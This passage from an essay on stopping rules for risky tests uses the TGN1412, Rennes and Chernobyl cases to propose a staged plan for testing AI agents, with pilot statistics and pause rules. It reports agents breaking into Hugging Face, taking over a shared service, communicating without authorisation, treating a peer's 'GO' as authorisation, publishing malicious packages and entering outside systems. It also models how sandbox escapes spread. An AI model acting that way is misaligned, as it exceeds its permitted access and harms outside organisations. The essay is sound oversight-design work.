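| 1% | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.059 |

Treating one person first protects later participants well from a harm that affects nearly everyone, as the harm from the drug TGN1412 did, but it hardly helps against a rare harm.

Gordon Duff's group, which investigated the trial, recommended giving the first dose of a novel, higher-risk drug to one person and waiting long enough for a reaction to develop. CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* adds that the group thought it might be better to try some drugs affecting the immune system in patients before healthy people. Science|Business' *Action needed from industry in wake of disastrous drug trial* calls separate dosing "blindingly obvious".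 Yet several groups of professionals had read the trial plan, which lacked this precaution, and the investigators' early findings appeared to clear the companies and the committees that had approved the trial.

### Rennes, 2016, and the revised European guideline

European regulators adopted a guideline on first trials in people in 2007. In 2016, a trial in Rennes, France, of a drug from the Portuguese company Bial led to one volunteer's death and the hospitalisation of five others, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *EMA publishes revised guidelines to reduce risk in first-in-human clinical trials*.

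Unlike the TGN1412 trial, this one had raised the dose in many stages. Volunteers had taken single doses of up to 100 milligrams, and others had taken up to 20 milligrams a day for ten days, without serious harm. The next group took 50 milligrams a day. On the evening of the fifth day, one man fell ill and went to hospital. The next morning, staff gave another dose to the other five people in his group who were taking the drug. A French government inquiry later criticised the trial centre for not checking on the man's condition first.

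Treating one volunteer first would have protected the others only if the Rennes staff had waited more than five days before treating the others. The right waiting period depends on how long the harm takes to appear, which may be unknown. The staff could still have acted on the evidence that a previously healthy man taking a new drug was in hospital.

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) recommends basing a drug's starting dose on the animal results, the smallest expected effect or the dose expected to be active, depending on how uncertain the researchers are. For healthy volunteers, the starting dose should normally be below the dose expected to be active. One person in each group should usually receive the drug before the others, including in groups that take repeated doses.

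Before moving to a higher dose, researchers review the results from all earlier groups. In the guideline's example, the plan requires 48 hours of safety data, but something serious happens to a volunteer on day seven. The reviewers should consider that event even though the plan did not require them to wait for it. The plan must also cap the increase from one dose to the next, and the steps should be smaller where the effect rises steeply.

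In a trial with healthy volunteers, dosing has to stop after one serious reaction, or after two people in a group have severe but less dangerous ones. The drug only has to be a possible cause, because staff rarely have proof on the first evening. A rule like this would have prevented the last doses at Rennes if someone had told the people giving them.

Drug trials have far better data than AI testing does, yet the European Medicines Agency's guideline still leaves many of the numbers to each trial's researchers. It sets no standard waiting period or maximum increase, so a careless team could comply on paper with a short wait and a large increase.

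### The Chernobyl turbine test, 1986

The operators at Chernobyl did not keep to the planned power level for their test or obey a rule that required them to shut down. Reactor 4 was about to close for maintenance on 25 April 1986, and staff first wanted to know whether a turbine that had lost its steam would generate enough electricity, as it slowed down, to keep cooling pumps running briefly in a power cut. According to Nuclear Engineering International, this would shorten the time the pumps went without power. It was a test of a safety system, and the plant had tried versions of it in 1982, 1984 and 1985.

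The plan for the Chernobyl test called for 700 megawatts of heat, about a fifth of full power. The most useful account of what happened instead is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, usually called INSAG-7.

#### The departure from the plan

At 14:00 the controller of the Kiev power grid asked the plant to postpone the test, so the reactor kept running at about half power until late in the evening. At 00:28, while staff were switching between control systems, the power fell to about 30 megawatts. Xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons, builds up in the fuel when a reactor's power falls and makes it hard to raise the power again. Staff withdrew more and more control rods to compensate, but by about 01:00 they had reached only 200 megawatts.

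They went ahead at 200 megawatts. INSAG-7 criticises them because they "did not stop and think" when they could not reach 700, and changed the test on the spot to suit the reactor. No rule prohibited running at 200 megawatts, but nobody had analysed whether it was safe, and the reactor was much less stable at low power. If the power rose, more of the cooling water turned to steam, and in this reactor more steam raised the power further.

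The operating rules required an immediate shutdown if the *reactivity margin*, roughly the braking power still in the core measured in control rods, fell to 15. Calculations after the accident put it at 8. The operators probably didn't know this, because the plant's computer took several minutes to calculate the margin and did not do so just before the test. The margin also determined whether the emergency rods could stop the reactor, but the operators thought the limit was only there to help them keep the power even across the core.

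The margin had already fallen to about 13 the previous morning. The reactor kept running, but the staff had reason to think the computer's figure was unreliable. A stopping rule is weak if people can't see the number it depends on and don't know what the rule is for.

#### Which disabled protections mattered

Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna in 1986 that the operators had caused the Chernobyl accident by breaking rules and switching off safety systems. The International Atomic Energy Agency's advisers largely accepted this explanation, then revised their view in INSAG-7 after two Soviet committees had published more evidence.

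| Protection | What staff did | Was it allowed? | Effect on the accident, according to INSAG-7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency cooling | Switched it off at 14:00 and left it off for more than 11 hours | The chief engineer had approved it for the test, but not for so long | None |
| Automatic shutdown when both turbines stop | Blocked it at 00:43 | Yes, at low power | It might have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier |
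| Shutdown when water in the steam drums is low | Left it at a less sensitive setting | No, on a technicality | None, and the less sensitive protection still worked |
| Minimum reactivity margin | Ran with about half the required margin | No | Made the reactor unstable and the emergency rods dangerous |

Disabling the safety systems whose loss sounds most alarming made no difference to the Chernobyl accident. The most important protection was a numerical limit that no automatic system enforced. INSAG-7 still treats the long period without emergency cooling as a bad sign, because it suggests that staff took such protections lightly.

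#### A stop button that made things worse

The test began at 01:23:04, and for the next 36 seconds the instruments showed nothing that called for action. Then an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, for reasons that investigators never established. Almost all the control rods were fully withdrawn, and a design flaw made each one briefly *increase* the reaction at the bottom of the core as it entered. The rods needed 18 seconds to go all the way in, but within about five seconds the power had risen to tens of times its starting level, and the reactor was destroyed moments later. *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, counts two deaths that night and 28 more within weeks from acute radiation sickness.

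Engineers at another plant had discovered the flaw in 1983. The reactor's chief designer told other plants about it and promised restrictions on withdrawing the rods, but never imposed them.

INSAG-7 calls the rods only "probably a decisive contributory factor", and the dispute continued after it was published. Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer in charge of the test, who went to prison for his part in it, argued in Nuclear Engineering International that the report was wrong about the state of the cooling water. He had a strong interest in blaming the reactor's design, as its designers had in blaming him. But in both accounts, the reactor had been impossible to stop safely for some time before anything looked wrong. A rule to stop at the first visible trouble would therefore have come too late, and the team needed a rule to stop as soon as it missed the planned power.

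### Stages for an AI test

An AI team can control at least four things that affect how much harm its agents could do: the capability of the model, the length of each run, the number of agents working at once, and what the agents can access. If the team increases several of these together and something goes wrong, it won't know which increase caused the problem. The table shows a hypothetical plan that changes one factor at a time.

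| Stage | Model | Agents | Longest run | Access | Question for the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Previous | 1 | 1 hour | Sealed sandbox | Do the logs and the stop command work? |
| 2 | New | 1 | 1 hour | Sealed sandbox | Does it probe the sandbox more than the old model? |
| 3 | New | 1 | 24 hours | Sealed sandbox | What does it do when it gets stuck? |
| 4 | New | 10 | 24 hours | Sealed sandbox | Has any agent found another's work? |
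| 5 | New | 100 | 24 hours | Sealed sandbox | Has the rate of blocked attempts per agent risen? |
| 6 | New | 100 | 24 hours | A few listed sites | Has any agent misused a site? |

Each stage keeps the earlier increases, so the team also sees how the factors combine. If it varied each factor separately from the smallest setting, it would never see many agents working for a full day before connecting them to anything. The six stages take about four days to run, and the five reviews between them take a day each, so the whole plan takes about nine days, compared with one day for the last stage alone.

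The size of each increase in exposure matters as much as the order of the stages. A model's success on long tasks can rise suddenly, as the earlier example of a 20-step task showed. Where behaviour can change that abruptly, the team should make smaller increases, as the European guideline advises for drugs. The table includes a stage with ten agents for this reason.

The previous model is useful for checking the equipment, but its clean record may not predict how the new model will behave, just as the monkeys' results did not predict how people would react in the TGN1412 trial. The team should therefore base the first level of exposure on what the new model might do with it, even if the previous model handled much more without incident.

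OpenAI adopted a form of staging after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Before allowing its largest planned training run, the company ran smaller training and evaluation jobs to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

### What a clean pilot shows

The 95% upper bounds given earlier for clean runs come from a general formula. If every run has the same independent chance p of an incident, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the value of p at which this falls to one in 20:

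(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

If a team followed a pilot of 100 incident-free runs with an evaluation of 10,000 runs, the 3% bound would allow for up to 300 expected incidents.

The incidents that Anthropic found in July show how little a pilot reveals about rare events. Anthropic's reviewers identified three incidents in about 141,000 runs. At that rate, the chance that a pilot of 1,000 runs would have seen none is

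(1 − 3 ÷ 141,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98.

After such a pilot, the upper bound would have been 0.3%, about 140 times the observed rate. The bound would have been correct, but no one could have learned from it that incidents would occur. The pilot would have needed about 141,000 runs, as many as the whole set of evaluations, to have a 95% chance of producing at least one incident.

A pilot is much better at finding common faults than rare ones. If something goes wrong in 1% of runs, there is a 95% chance that it will happen at least once in 300 runs. The team should expect its early stages to catch a broken target, a misleading prompt or a habit that most agents share. To guard against rare incidents, the team has to limit the damage an agent could do, whatever the pilot showed.

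#### When runs are not independent

Faults often cluster. Anthropic's three incidents involved six runs, four of them from one exercise in which the fictional target shared its name with a real company. The chance of trouble was high in that exercise and close to zero in most others. A pilot that left out that exercise would have missed its fault, however many runs the pilot included.

Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of runs. If there are m runs of each task, and r measures how strongly results on the same task resemble each other, from 0 to 1, then n runs are worth only about

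n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. Suppose that a pilot consists of 1,000 runs, with 20 on each of 50 tasks. If r is 0, the upper bound is 0.3%. If r is 0.3, the pilot is worth about 150 runs and the bound rises to 2%. If every run of a task turns out the same way, it is worth only 50, and the bound is 6%. It is usually better to try more tasks than to repeat the same ones.

Agents that communicate cause a more serious problem, because one agent's discovery can change what all the others do. If each of 1,000 separate agents has a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a way out of its sandbox, the chance that at least one gets out is about 10%, and the expected number outside is 0.1. If an agent that finds the way out can tell the rest, the chance that anyone gets out is still about 10%, but all 1,000 may follow, so the expected number outside rises to up to 95. A pilot with ten agents would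 miss the problem 99.9% of the time.

According to OpenAI, unauthorised communication between its agents often began when one agent left a note or file in a shared system for its own later use. Other agents found it and realised they could use the system to cooperate. Reviewers should therefore check for such notes and files between stages, even if every agent has stayed within its limits, because a harmless note shows that the runs are no longer separate.

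### Deciding to stop

People who receive an alert during a test have to decide quickly how to respond, usually without knowing whether the alert is real. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has expected people responding to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is a false alarm.

The important part of the rule is that staff must pause the test by default when the system ranks an alert among the most severe. In June, OpenAI's staff traced an alert to real agent activity and still let the test continue. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause it if the alert had received that ranking. Under the European drug guideline, a possible link to the drug is similarly enough to stop dosing.

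A pause has to come from outside the agents. During the July attack, one of OpenAI's agents hesitated because it recognised that the target was outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" on their message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

#### False alarms

If real incidents are rare, most alerts will be false even with a good monitor. Suppose that one run in 10,000 involves a serious breach, and that the monitor catches it but also wrongly flags 1% of the other runs. The team will get about 100 false alarms for each real one. It is still worth pausing every time if pauses are cheap. With a breach that would do 1,000 units of harm, and a pause that would prevent half of it, the expected benefit of pausing after any one alert is about

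0.01 × 500 = 5,

so the team should pause if doing so costs less than 5.

People stop trusting a monitor that is nearly always wrong, much as the officers on the ships near Bikini doubted an accurate radiation meter. The best remedy is to make runs easy to pause. If the team can freeze a run and resume it from a saved copy, a false alarm delays the work by half an hour and the staff have less reason to argue about it. The team can also measure the false alarm rate in the early stages, when a missed alert would do little damage, and adjust the monitor before the next stage. It should not make the monitor less sensitive during a stage just because the alerts are inconvenient.

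#### Pressure to finish

The staff at Chernobyl had already waited half a day to run their test, and the reactor was about to shut down for maintenance. If they had cancelled, they would probably have had to wait for the next shutdown. INSAG-7 does not establish how much this influenced them, but it concludes that Soviet regulators could not counter the pressure to keep producing power. An AI team may also feel pressure to go ahead with a test because of a release date, a rented cluster or an outside evaluator whose access is about to end.

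A plan can counter some of this pressure by making it easier to stop than to continue. Under the European guideline, researchers may extend a review within limits set in the plan, but they need formal approval to shorten one. If a dose triggers a rule against going higher, they may not repeat it, and any further dose must be lower. An AI team could let anyone on duty stop a run, but require the independent approver's consent to restart it, and then only from an earlier stage. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests two days after investigators discovered that agents had taken over a shared service. Restarting with a few closely watched agents would have exposed outsiders to less risk, though so few agents might have missed the flaw that later ones found.

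It helps to commit to stopping before there is pressure to continue. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns, and notes that its policy already committed it to pausing if a model reached the Critical level. This is only one case, and the company could have changed the policy. But the managers who ordered the pause could point to an existing commitment instead of having to argue for pausing from scratch.

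### When stopping comes too late

A stopping rule works only if people can respond before the harm is done. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's new monitoring aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and adds about 20% to the computing cost. Responders then have another 30 minutes to investigate, so an agent could act for about an hour before anyone paused it. The malicious package that Mythos 5 published in Anthropic's tests was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. If both steps had taken the full time, the rule would have done almost nothing to limit that harm.

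When harm can happen quickly, the controls have to act automatically. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. An automatic system would respond sooner, but it could also stop many good runs, and it needs testing under the conditions where it will have to work. Chernobyl's emergency rods were adequate in many reactor states but dangerous in the one the test had created. Ending an agent's process may also leave stolen passwords valid and published files online. The team should find out at an early stage what remains after it stops a run and who can remove it.

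Staging can also fail when harms appear slowly, because the team may have moved to the next stage before it sees them. Anthropic's models had entered other organisations' systems months before anyone noticed. A one-day wait between stages would not have helped unless someone had also read the records. The wait should last at least as long as it takes to review the records, and longer if an agent could have left behind something that acts later.

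Some tests cannot begin with a small exposure. A bomb either explodes or does not, and a single escape of a virus that spreads easily can start an outbreak. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back after the first thousand downloads. The team may still be able to stage the work that leads up to the final step, for example by testing the components or a weaker version. Once the final step starts, it is too late to stop, so safety depends entirely on the prediction, the limit on the worst case and the containment.
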